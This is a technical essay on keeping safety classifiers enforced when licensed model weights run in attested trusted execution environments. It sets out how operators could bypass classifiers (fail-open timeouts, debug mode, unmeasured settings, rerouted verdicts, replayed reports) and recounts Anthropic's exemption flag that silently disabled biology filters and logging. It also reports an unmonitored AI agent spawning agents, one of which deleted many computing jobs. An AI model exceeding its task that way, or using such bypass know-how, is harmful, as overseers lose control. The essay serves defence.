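If the operator gets all 100 dangerous requests through in a day, the number of unfiltered requests rises from 10,000 to about 10,100, and the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.101%. A licensor that watches the daily rate would take that for ordinary variation. Even an alarm set at twice the normal rate wouldn't go off until there were another 10,000 unfiltered requests in a day.

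The safeguard depends on the classifier being available whenever the model is. An operator with ordinary control of the host and its network can make the classifier unavailable while the model keeps running, without reading protected memory, altering a program or opening the server.

Attestation would not reveal that answers were going out unfiltered. Suppose the licensor's approved software waits two seconds for the classifier's verdict and then answers without it. That rule is part of the approved code, so the measurement still matches, and the attestation report doesn't record how often the wait timed out. A separate report from the classifier's machine would show only that the right classifier is loaded, not whether its verdicts reach the model in time.

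### Making the model wait for a verdict

The licensor can close this gap by having the approved software release an answer only after it receives a valid verdict that the answer is safe. The software also needs a strict definition of a valid verdict. LiteLLM sensibly accepts a reply from Gray Swan's check only if the reply reports no error and contains a number from 0 to 1, and treats everything else as a failed check. By default, however, LiteLLM still lets the request through when the check fails.

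If the verdict crosses the operator's network, the operator could replay an old "safe" verdict, which the format alone would not prevent. The classifier should sign each verdict together with a hash of the text it read and a random number from the model server, so that the verdict is valid for only one answer. For streamed answers, the software has to hold each chunk until its verdict arrives, as Azure does by default.

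It is simpler to run the classifier inside the same trusted execution environment as the model, as the previous section recommended for other reasons. The two then communicate through protected memory, so the operator has no connection between them to cut. AISIX is a small-scale example of the benefit. Its built-in checks for keywords and personal data run inside the gateway, so they don't depend on an outside service that could fail to respond. They can still fail on content the gateway cannot read, such as a malformed request.

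Even with the classifier inside the virtual machine, the operator still decides how many processors the machine gets and can pause it at any time. If the software fails closed, starving the classifier of processor time only slows or stops the model. But sharing a machine could make things worse if the software fails open, because heavy traffic to the model would take processor time from the classifier. The licensor therefore needs to both move the classifier inside and make the software fail closed, and the measurement has to cover the failure rule as well as the classifier.

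The licensor should also test the software by making the classifier fail. It can stop the classifier, delay it past the time limit, overload it, and make it return nonsense, checking each time that no text comes out. It should repeat the tests on every route, with streaming on and off.

The settings alone don't reliably show what happens when a filter fails. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the settings Fiddler recommends but silently ignore some of them, including one that governs errors. Cisco documents old DefenseClaw settings that administrators can still edit but that have no effect on the failures they appear to control. Earlier versions of API7's AISIX ignored the fail-open setting on its built-in checks, and an upgrade made it work. After that upgrade, the gateway would let unreadable requests through for any customer who had already switched the setting on.

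These tests are more useful for measured software than for an ordinary gateway, because the licensor can withhold the key from any image that has not passed them. The tests must be repeated for each new image.

### The cost of failing closed

One objection to failing closed is that it turns every classifier fault into an outage. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool because a helper program is restarting is worse than a short gap in inspection. It recommends blocking on every kind of failure only for regulated services shared by several customers, and tells their operators to set up an alarm that calls someone as soon as the helper goes down. A hospital that uses a licensed model to summarise patient records would have a more serious complaint than a developer, because almost none of its requests involve what the classifier is meant to detect.

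Failing closed disrupts few requests when faults are brief and random. At 10 million requests a day and a 0.1% timeout rate, it holds up 10,000 requests. If the software retries each check once and the failures are independent, about 10 of them fail again and the other 9,990 are only delayed.

Retrying does not help in a real outage, and each hour without a classifier stops about 417,000 requests. A second copy of the classifier would make such outages much rarer. If each copy works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about 32 seconds a year, so total downtime is roughly the 8.8 hours that the model causes on its own. The real gain would be smaller because copies share some faults, such as a bad update. The second copy also needs memory and processor time that the operator would rather use for paying traffic.

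The licensor can limit the damage further by making only the critical filters fail closed. If a classifier for biological weapons fails, the model should stop, but a customer's own filter for rude language can fail open without affecting anyone else. During long outages, the approved software could switch to a weaker model that is safe to run without the classifier. The hospital would get poorer summaries for a few hours, but nobody would get unfiltered answers from the stronger model.

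Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the classifier stop the service. This is a drawback where outsiders can send requests, though limiting each user's requests reduces the risk. It gives a hostile operator no new ability, since the operator could already switch off the server.

Requiring the system to fail closed also gives the operator a reason to keep the classifier running, because the operator's own service stops when the classifier does. If the system fails open, an operator can save money and get unfiltered answers by giving the classifier too little capacity. Preventing this is worth some downtime when the licence requires the safeguard. If a customer cannot accept any downtime, the licensor should give it a model that does not need the classifier.

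## The internal flag that switched off Anthropic's biology classifiers

Developers sometimes exempt traffic from their safety classifiers on purpose. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, need to see what it would write without a filter. Anthropic planned from the start to give some users models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an exemption that spread much too far and went unnoticed for eleven months.

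The developer made this mistake internally, and no operator was trying to evade a licence. It is relevant to licensed weights because a legitimate exemption also switched off the record that would have exposed the mistake. An operator could deliberately exploit the same kind of exemption.

### A flag with two effects

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including classifiers meant to stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, these classifiers did not cover the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. On such platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers, and the developer uses the results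 in training.

About 50,000 people had this access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. They produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which the contractors' traffic also carried. The flag turned off both blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so none of them reached a reviewer. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations. However, it had no list of the ones worth reading. Azure's filter leaves an error marker when it is down, but the exempt traffic at Anthropic left no such marker.

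A log that contains only violations looks the same whether a classifier finds nothing or never runs. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 over the eleven months, or between three and four a day. A working log would probably have shown a similar rate, especially since some contractors' job was to write dangerous prompts. An alarm for any week without an entry could have revealed the problem in May 2025. Sending a prompt that the classifier reliably blocks through each platform every day could have done the same.

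### What the review could find

Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same infrastructure and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

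The sample of red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part of this review. Anthropic admits in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, perhaps as a red-teamer. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 and looked like ordinary work. If 34 of those transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Reading flagged transcripts also can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

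Anthropic's second argument doesn't depend on the search. Most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic believes that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. It therefore considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, disputes the general premise, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems and a single good answer could solve one of them. The commentary still accepts Anthropic's overall rating of the biological risk as low.

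Anthropic says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not considered the feedback platforms in its previous risk report, from February 2026, and has now raised that report's rating of the risk from very low to low.

After mid-July, according to thezvi, Anthropic discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models. This failure had also gone unnoticed, partly because a filter that removes nothing raises no error.

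Sometimes unlogged activity can't be reconstructed later. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee, exempt from logging, whose AI agent started other agents that nobody monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

Attestation would not reveal this kind of exemption on an operator's server. The code that reads the flag is part of the approved software, so the measurement matches however many requests carry the flag. If the customer's gateway sets the flag, an employee who can edit the gateway's settings can turn off both the blocking and the record of it.

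### Debug mode

Processors have a comparable exemption. Chip makers provide a debug mode so that developers can look inside a TEE when their software crashes. Whoever launches the protected program chooses whether to use debug mode, and on an operator's server, the operator launches it.

| Platform | What debug mode exposes | How attestation reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The host can read and change the virtual machine's memory and processor state | A field beside the measurement, which stays the same |
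| AMD SEV-SNP | The hypervisor can have the chip decrypt the virtual machine's memory or write to it | The launch policy, in its own field beside an unchanged measurement |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The parent machine can read whatever the program prints to its console | Measurements consisting entirely of zeros |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Developers can use debugging and profiling tools on the GPU's work | A debug status in the verified result |

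AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that a customer splits off from a larger one in Amazon's cloud. Their debug mode exposes less than Intel's or AMD's, but a program under development may well print secrets to its console. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps and performance counters, which record the chip's activity, can undermine the protection on GPUs.

On Intel's and AMD's chips, the measurement covers what the machine loaded, not whether it launched in debug mode, so the approved items in the first section's toy example would still give 63 in debug mode. The signature would be genuine and the random number fresh. A verifier that checked all three but ignored the debug field would approve the machine, and the key service would send the key to a virtual machine whose memory the operator can read. The operator could then copy the weights and run them anywhere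 without a classifier.

AWS's approach is safer by default, because zeros never match an approved measurement. But a developer might add the zeros to the key policy to run a test, then forget to remove them. Because zeros don't identify a particular program, the policy would then accept any program in debug mode, including one written to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly say that if weights can be decrypted in a debug-mode TEE, they can probably be decrypted outside it too.

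The key service has to make this check from outside, before it releases anything, because the protected program can't reliably make it itself. The program could request its own attestation report and stop if debug mode is on, but a host that can write to the program's memory could change the result. On Intel's and AMD's chips, one check per launch is enough, because the operator cannot switch a running virtual machine into debug mode.

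Any operator can cause this failure, because it requires only the right to launch a virtual machine. It arises from assuming that a matching measurement means the machine is closed. The chip reports the machine's actual state in a signed field, so a single rule in the key policy that checks that field prevents the failure. The rule has to cover every component, since a processor in normal mode does little to protect weights on a GPU in developer mode.

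### Maintenance access

An operator may be able to get into a machine through its own software even when debug mode is off. If the licensor approves a guest image that contains a remote shell (a command line reached over the network), the operator can log in and stop the classifier, even though the measurement matches and the debug field shows that debug mode is off. NVIDIA's example image, described earlier, allows no such login.

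Crash dumps are easier to overlook. When a program fails, many operating systems save a copy of its memory so that engineers can find the cause. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the key that decrypts them is typically 32 bytes long and could end up in a small dump. An operator with the encrypted weights on its own disks could then use the key to decrypt them. The licensor can turn dumps off, or have the software encrypt them so that only the licensor can read them. But encrypted dumps may contain the customer's prompts, and a customer that bought the server to keep its data private will probably object to the licensor reading them.

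Verbose logs can leak keys in the same way, and they can also make the classifier easier to evade. Suppose the classifier blocks any prompt that scores above 0.8 and the log records each score. A user who sees only refusals has to guess whether a new wording is closer to getting through. A user who can read the log sees that one change lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.88 and can make more changes like it. Scores should go in records that the customer's staff cannot read.

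During support sessions, a server maker may ask for a bundle of diagnostic files, or the licensor's own engineers may want to log in to the customer's machine. Anyone who obtains the engineers' credentials can use the same login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving out the small management programs, or agents, that cloud companies often install inside virtual machines. They add that administrators who cannot log in may still be able to copy or reconfigure a machine from outside.

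Outsiders find it hard to confirm that an operator has removed such access. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the basis of its cloud servers, to give its own staff no means of access. It promised this in its service terms and had the security company NCC Group examine the design.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. Apple owns and runs the servers, so the design protects users from Apple's own staff. The system has no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and nobody can switch a production server into developer mode. Only records that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server, and staff get no special access even during an outage.

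Apple also publishes the measurements of its production software in a public log, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested software appears there. If Apple added a shell, it would have to publish the build containing the shell, and outside researchers could find it. For licensed weights, the licensor's key service could check the attested software, as the user's device does, and withhold keys from any build that includes a shell or similar access.

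Faults are harder to diagnose and repair without a shell on the server. Suppose a bug crashes the model server once in every million requests, and a hospital sends its single server 20,000 requests a day, so the server crashes about once every 50 days. An engineer with a shell could examine the server after the first crash, but an engineer without one has only the records that someone chose in advance to collect. If those don't explain the fault, the licensor has to add a measurement, approve a new build, install it and wait about another 50 days for the next crash.

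A company with a thousand such servers would see 20 crashes a day and could learn something from each new build within hours. It could also take a faulty server out of service without users noticing, whereas the hospital would lose its model. Apple's approach therefore suits a large fleet better than a single machine in a customer's building. A licensor that adopts it for small sites should expect to keep an identical server so its engineers can try to reproduce customers' faults.

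### Builds, keys and logs

The licensor can keep debugging mostly convenient by maintaining two builds. The production build has no shell, crash dumps or verbose logs. The debug build has all of them but receives only dummy weights, which are random numbers in the same arrangement as the real model's weights. Many faults in loading, memory and networking depend on the model's size rather than its values, so engineers can reproduce them with dummy weights, which are worthless to a thief. Engineers can work on the licensor's premises to debug faults that appear only with the real weights.

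The key service for the real weights should refuse the debug build and any build launched in debug mode. It should also reject a report whose debug field is missing or unreadable. A separate key service for the dummy weights makes it harder for a rule written for testing to end up in production. Before each release, the licensor can launch the production build in debug mode and confirm that no key arrives.

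Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights. If a customer restarts its server once a month, a request for the key on any other day should be investigated.

No exemption should be able to turn off the log. The approved software can log each request before it checks for an exemption, then record whether the request passed, was blocked or was exempt. If it also numbers its answers, missing entries can be detected. For example, if a server has given 1,000,000 answers and logged 998,000, then 2,000 entries are missing. The entries don't need to include the prompts, so the customer can keep those private. With such a log, Anthropic would have seen hundreds of thousands of exempt exchanges a day from people outside the company.

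Exemptions should also be tied to named people and expire. In a separate incident described by The Next Web, a few of Anthropic's contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using its models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. An exemption signed for one person and checked on every request would have been useless to anyone else who found the same way in.

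For licensed weights, the licensor can leave exemptions out of the standard build. A vaccine laboratory that needs unfiltered answers about viruses would get a separate build with its own reference value, and the key service would release that build's key only to the laboratory's servers. Attestation would then show which customers are running without the filter. The licensor would have to test and update another build for each kind of exemption, which is manageable for a few laboratories but not for hundreds of customers with slightly different needs.

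## Settings loaded after measurement in WhatsApp's Private Processing

When a protected machine starts, it may load settings, certificates and hardware descriptions from the host as well as its approved build. If the measurement doesn't cover these, the operator can change them without changing the attestation report. The security companies Trail of Bits and NCC Group found such gaps in 2025 when Meta hired them to examine Private Processing, the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features.

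WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Summarising a long chat takes a language model too large for most phones, so the phone has to send the messages to a server. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes how the company tries to summarise the messages there without being able to read them. Pogorelec's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) reports that Meta is now extending this design to its AI glasses.

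The phone connects to a program called the orchestrator, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The orchestrator sends the messages to a language model in a second virtual machine, then sends the summary to a third, where a model called the Output Guard checks it against Meta's standards. Before sending anything, the phone checks the orchestrator's attestation report. It also looks for a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps a log of the measurements Meta has published. The orchestrator checks the other two machines in the same way.

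In Private Processing, Meta is the operator and the phone is the verifier. With a licensed model, the licensor's key service would be the verifier, and the operator would want the weights or unfiltered answers instead of private messages. The same faults matter in both cases because the operator controls the host and the verifier relies on attestation to detect tampering.

### What the auditors examined

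*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by six Trail of Bits consultants, who spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025. They had the source code and could run the system on modified hosts. They assumed the attackers were Meta employees with lasting physical access to the servers. They did not review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware or try any physical tampering.

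Trail of Bits reported 28 findings, eight of them high severity. By the final version of the report, in August 2025, Meta had fixed 16, including six of the high-severity findings, and partly fixed four, including the other two. The eight it did not fix were all minor. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which Trail of Bits published in April 2026, concludes that the faults came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from the idea of a TEE, and that other companies are likely to repeat them.

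### Two inputs outside the measurement

At launch, the host gave each virtual machine a small disk of configuration files and certificates. One file contained settings that the operating system passes to programs as they start, and some such settings can make a program load extra code. Nothing measured or validated the disk. An employee who could log in to the host or alter the disk's contents could therefore have run their own code inside the protected machine with full administrator rights. The phone would still have received a valid report, because the machine had started the approved software that the hardware had measured.

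Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings in that file. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, dashes or underscores. This stops anyone from using the file to load code. As a more lasting change, Hess and colleagues also recommended that programs read outside data from ordinary configuration files, because settings passed through the operating system can affect far more than the program they were meant for.

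The host also supplied tables that tell the guest's operating system what hardware it has. These tables can contain small programs that can read and write memory, and the operating system runs them as it discovers each device. The tables were not part of the guest's initial memory, so the launch measurement did not include them. The auditors confirmed the problem on a test machine by supplying a table that described a nonexistent device and wrote a harmless value to an address they chose. An attacker would have needed administrator access to the host, which every operator has.

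Meta fixed this by replacing the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, with one based on an open-source Google project. The measured launch data now include the expected hash of the hardware table, and the bootloader checks the table it receives against that hash. If an operator alters the table, the check fails, and if they also alter the expected hash to match, the measurement changes.

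If the protected machine had held licensed weights, either gap would have let the operator read them from inside it or stop the classifier there. The key service would still have released the key as usual.

### A version number that the firmware filled in itself

AMD regularly fixes security flaws in the firmware that produces its attestation reports, so a verifier has to reject reports from old versions. WhatsApp checked the version number in the report, but the firmware writes that number, so an attacker who has taken over the firmware can make it report any version.

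AMD's design provides a better source. Each chip derives its signing key from a secret inside the chip and the firmware version. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and earlier ones, but not for later ones. AMD issues a certificate for each key that records the key's firmware version.

Suppose the minimum acceptable version is 8, and an attacker has a chip running version 5, which has a known flaw. The attacker can make the chip's report show version 8. But the chip can't produce the version 8 key, so it signs the report with its version 5 key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists version 5. WhatsApp would have accepted this report because it checked only the version in the report. It now requires the versions in the report and certificate to match and to meet the minimum.

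This attack requires a chip with old firmware and a way to direct traffic to it. The phone could have detected the attack by comparing the attestation report with a certificate it already received, but it did not make that comparison. A licensor that writes its own key service can easily make the same mistake.

### Reports that stayed valid forever

Another high-severity finding was that the phone could not tell when the chip had made a Private Processing report. The report contained a hash of the connection's public key, which tied the report to whoever held the matching private key, but it did not contain a random number from the phone. The server could therefore use one report for any number of connections.

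Extracting a private key from a protected machine may take physical access, special equipment and many failed attempts, but with this fault an attacker would have needed to succeed only once. They could have extracted the key in a laboratory, then taken it and its report to an ordinary computer and posed as a genuine protected machine from then on. Trail of Bits points out that without the fault, a stolen session key would normally expose only one session.

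Meta's servers now put a random number from the phone's opening message into every report, and the phone checks that the number matches. For future systems, the auditors recommend tying the report to a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

A key service that accepted old attestation reports would have a similar problem, because it encrypts the weights' key with a public key from the report. An attacker who extracted the matching private key in March could present the March report in September and obtain the key to any later model that ran on the same approved software.

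### Approvals without an end date

NCC Group's team spent 115 person-days on its own review in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed the remaining one. The team also noticed that WhatsApp was not checking the firmware version in AMD's certificate.

One of Trail of Bits' most notable findings was that Cloudflare's signature on a measurement had no end date, so an attacker could have kept using any old version of the virtual machine indefinitely, including versions with known flaws. The phone would have received a new report from a genuine chip, with a measurement that Meta had published. Meta added a timestamp to each signature, and by the end of the review, approvals of virtual machine images expired after three weeks.

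Three weeks is a long time for a serious flaw, so Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software. Meta says it issues a new list every three hours and that each list's signature lasts 24 hours. A host that presents an old list can therefore hide a withdrawal for at most a day.

Another finding was that the virtual machine set up any network connection the host offered, including ones it did not need. Private data could have left through such a connection. With a licensed model, requests could also reach the model through an unexpected connection without passing the classifier. Meta fixed this, and its virtual machines no longer have ordinary network interfaces.

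Bakos Lang and colleagues also observed that the machines running the models did not check the orchestrator, although the orchestrator checks them. They considered this a limited risk for WhatsApp, which aims to protect users' messages. In a system meant to enforce a safety classifier, the same gap would let an operator bypass the classifier by connecting directly to the model's machine, as with the customer's gateway in NVIDIA's design.

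Hess and colleagues found that a check on private files, such as the model's weights, could fail without stopping the main program. The check failed open, like Azure's content filter, but at launch instead of on each request. Meta made the main program depend on the check, and a test confirmed that the program no longer starts if the check fails.

An approved measurement may also belong to software that nobody has examined properly. At the time of the audit, Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader by hand, and outsiders could not rebuild it from source. The auditors described how one engineer could slip in a bootloader that compares only the first few bytes of each hash. The bootloader would pass every ordinary test and Meta would publish its measurement, but it would accept altered software. Meta has since automated its builds and controls their components, but outsiders still could not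 reproduce the full image when the audit closed.

### A change between the check and the use

A long-known software fault occurs when a program checks something, somebody changes it, and the program then uses the changed version. Suppose a model server reads its policy file from the operator's disk, confirms that the file's hash matches, then reads the file again to load the rules. The operator controls the disk and can return the approved file for the first reading and a different one for the second.

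To prevent a file from being changed between check and use, the software can copy it into protected memory, check the copy, and then use that same copy. Meta says its virtual machine copies each application container, measures it, verifies it and only then starts it. The virtual machine loads each container once, at boot, and has to restart to load a different version. Meta says it adopted this rule because of the gap between check and use.

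The freshness faults follow the same pattern over weeks or months. The check on an old report was correct when the chip made it, and the approval of an old image was correct when Cloudflare signed it, but an attacker later stole a key or a researcher found a flaw.

By contrast, nothing ever checked the configuration disk or the hardware tables. Requesting reports more often would not have exposed a change to them, because every new report would also have left them out. The licensor has to find any such unmeasured input and either measure it or validate it strictly. For data altered after measurement, the licensor has to shorten or eliminate the gap between check and use.

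Trail of Bits suggests that Meta could have caught many of the faults through negative testing, supplying bad inputs and checking that the system refuses them. To find unprotected inputs, a licensor can list everything the host gives to the virtual machine, alter each item in turn, and check whether the machine stops or the key service withholds the key. If neither happens, the item is unprotected.

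### Disks that the machine has to write to

Software that never changes is fairly easy to protect after launch. Meta's virtual machines use a Linux feature that checks each block of the main system disk against a measured hash whenever the machine reads that block. A disk that the machine also writes to has no single approved hash, because its contents change. A system running a licensed model might use such a disk to store usage counts, logs and updates to its rules.

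The usual answer is to encrypt the disk with a key that exists only inside the protected virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports that eight confidential-computing systems did this unsafely. In the standard Linux format, an encrypted disk begins with a header describing how to decrypt it, and nothing protected that header from changes. Someone with access to the disk could alter the header so that the virtual machine accepted the disk and wrote its secrets there without effective encryption. They could then read and change everything on it.

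An operator always has that access, and attestation would not have revealed the change, because the approved software was running as written. The affected projects fixed the problem before Trail of Bits published it. One of them was Constellation, which runs groups of confidential virtual machines. *CVE-2025-58356*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity of Constellation's flaw at 8.3 out of 10. The developer's advisory, as reproduced in the vulnerability database Strobes, describes a fix in which the machine copies the header into encrypted memory before checking it, so the host can't change it between the check and the use.

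Even sound encryption doesn't stop an operator from restoring an old copy of the disk. Suppose the licence allows 1 million requests a month and the machine keeps the count on its encrypted disk. The operator copies the disk on the first day, when the count is 0, and restores that copy on the twentieth, when the count has reached 990,000. The copy is genuine, so it decrypts correctly and the machine starts counting from 0 again. To detect this, the machine needs a record that the operator can't alter, such as the latest count on the licensor's server.

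### Six inputs to a licensed model

Several inputs that determine how well a safeguard works are small, change often and tend to be stored outside the main image. The table assumes the host supplies each one unless the licensor has arranged otherwise. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and a model adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.

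| Input | Who can change it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Anyone who can edit the host's settings disk | Build it into the measured image, or accept only a value the licensor has signed |
| Policy file | Whoever stores or delivers rule updates | Licensor signs each version with a number, and the software refuses lower numbers |
| System prompt | The customer's developers, often for good reason | Measure the licensor's part and keep the customer's text separate |
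| Model adapter | Anyone who can write to the model's storage | Licensor approves each adapter's hash, in a file format that cannot contain code |
| Classifier address | The network administrator | Put the classifier in the same image, or demand a report showing that the machine at that address runs the right classifier |
| Clock | The host's administrator | Use the processor's protected counter and a signed time from outside |

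Meta's fix for its configuration file, which checks length and characters, would not be enough to protect a classifier threshold. If a classifier blocks every prompt that scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, an operator could raise the threshold to 1.0, which would pass the check because it is three characters long and contains only digits and a dot. The classifier would still record a score for every request but would never block one. The approved software has to check the value's effect as well as its format, for instance by refusing any threshold above 0.8.

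Meta seems to have moved in this direction. In 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues listed four kinds of item in Meta's transparency log: virtual machine images, application containers with their configuration, models and system prompts. The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper also lists the thresholds for its integrity checks and the database those checks use. The attestation agent, a program inside the virtual machine, gathers the signed entries for everything it has loaded, and the chip's report includes a hash of the whole collection. A licensor's key service could use the same arrangement to check a server's threshold before releasing the key.

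Signed settings are more convenient than settings built into the image, because the licensor can tighten a threshold without building and approving a new image. But the signature proves only that the licensor once approved the value, so an operator could keep using last year's looser policy file, whose signature is still valid. Version numbers prevent this only if the software keeps a record of the highest number so far, and an operator who can restore an earlier copy of the disk may be able to erase that record. The key service should specify the lowest acceptable version each time it releases a key.

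Customers often have good reasons to write their own system prompt. For example, a hospital may want the model to answer in plain language and never suggest a dose. The licensor can allow this as long as the classifier reads all the text that reaches the model, including the customer's instructions, and those instructions can't change the classifier's rules.

Adapters need more caution because they can undo the refusals that the developer trained into the model. In some file formats, they can also contain code. Hess and colleagues found that Private Processing loaded its models from files in such a format, so a model file could run a hidden program when the server opened it. Meta switched to software that does not accept the format.

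When a classifier runs on another machine, the licensor has to check which approved program is answering. The auditors found that WhatsApp did not properly distinguish between kinds of approved software, and Meta's first fix still let a program accept any trusted kind of TEE when it should have accepted only a particular one. If a licensed model's server had the same flaw, the operator could point the classifier address at a different approved program, perhaps one that returns a harmless reply to everything. By October 2026, Meta's policies specified which services each service may trust.

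Expiry dates need a clock that the operator can't set back. Meta now combines a counter in AMD's processor, which the host can't influence, with a signed time that the virtual machine obtains at boot. The phone also sends its own time, and the server uses whichever is later, so an early time from one source can't make an expired approval valid again. An operator that is also the end user controls both the phone and the host, so a licensed server should take its signed time from the licensor or another party the operator does not control.

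### A key that lasts for an hour

A licensor can release the key to the weights once, when the server starts, or require the server to prove every hour that it is still running the approved software. As with the expiry date for air-gapped servers, that software has to enforce the limit by erasing the key and the decrypted weights. Each renewal needs a new random number from the key service so that the operator can't reuse an old report.

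Suppose a customer restarts its server once a month. The server rereads its policy file whenever the file changes. Before each hourly renewal, it hashes the current file and puts the hash in a new attestation report. Each row of the table describes a separate day that starts with a healthy server.

| Event | Key released once at launch | Key renewed every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20: licensor withdraws an image with a serious flaw | Server runs until the next monthly restart | Server stops at 11:00 |
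| 12:10: operator replaces the policy file | Nobody notices | Key service refuses the 13:00 renewal |
| 13:05: operator replaces the file, then restores it at 13:55 | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| 14:20: attacker uses a bug to disable the classifier in memory | Nobody notices | Nobody notices, because the launch measurement stays the same |
| 15:10: attacker copies the key out of the machine | The copy keeps working | The copy keeps working |

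Hourly renewal works best against the flawed image, because the licensor already knows about the problem and can refuse the next renewal. It works less well against the replaced policy file. The server used the wrong rules for 50 minutes, which is about 347,000 requests at 10 million a day. An operator that knows the schedule can replace the file just after one renewal and restore it just before the next.

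The software could catch the brief swap by recording every file it loads in a running hash, which cannot return to its earlier value. Refusing any policy file without a current signature would be better still, because the wrong rules would never take effect. Repeated attestation is therefore a poor substitute for checking each input before use.

Because the model depends on the key service for renewals, a fault there lasting over an hour would stop every customer's server. The licensor can reduce this risk by having the software renew early. If each renewal lasts four hours and the server renews every 15 minutes, the model keeps running through any outage shorter than 3 hours and 45 minutes. After the licensor withdraws an image, an honest operator's server would be refused renewal within 15 minutes. A hostile operator could block the refusal, but its server would still stop within four hours.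 In choosing how long each renewal lasts, the licensor has to weigh the longest outage its customers must be able to withstand against the longest time it can let a hostile operator continue.

A restart can remove some changes that a renewal does not, because the machine reloads the approved software and loses whatever an attacker altered in memory. Meta regularly restarts all its virtual machines, and with many servers it can move users to another machine first. A customer with a single server would have to wait for the weights to reload. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes and load at 2 gigabytes per second, each restart takes a little over four minutes, or about 25 hours a year for daily restarts and 3.6 hours for weekly ones. An attacker who knows the bug can use it again after every restart, until the licensor repairs the software and stops renewing keys for the old image.

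## TEE.fail and GPU reports not tied to one machine

A key service checks reports from the processor and the GPU before releasing a key. Both reports can be genuine, recent and correct even if the two chips are in different buildings. If nothing ties the reports together, an operator can present a report from a protected GPU elsewhere as if it came from a machine whose own GPU is unprotected.

Intel (2026) documents a composite attestation service in which a program collects one set of evidence from the confidential virtual machine and another from the GPU's driver. Intel checks the processor's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results in one signed token. The token proves that both checks succeeded, but it doesn't by itself prove that the processor and GPU are connected.

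*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, describes a signing key that the GPU derives from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. The signed report identifies the firmware and driver. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI across protected processors and GPUs, the report also includes the verifier's random number. But a GPU signs whatever number it receives, so an operator can forward the licensor's number to a distant GPU and return the signed report.

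Normally, software inside the virtual machine links the GPU's report to that machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that NVIDIA's official driver sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and is the starting point for trusting the GPU's report. If a licensor includes that driver in the measured image and has the software decrypt the weights only after checking the GPU at the other end of the session, an operator can't substitute an unprotected GPU.

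This works only if the processor's report is true. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing across many machines, likewise relies on the processor to establish trust in the GPU. An operator who can forge the processor's report can combine it with a GPU report from another machine and pass the check without running any approved software.

### A model and a classifier in separate TEEs

The same fault can occur between a model and its safety classifier. Suppose the model runs in one TEE and the classifier in another. The key service receives a valid report from each and releases the key to the weights. The model server is meant to send each answer to the classifier's network address and wait for a verdict.

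The operator controls the network, so it only has to change a route to send the model's answers to its own program, which approves everything, instead of to the real classifier. Both reports still pass because both approved programs are running.

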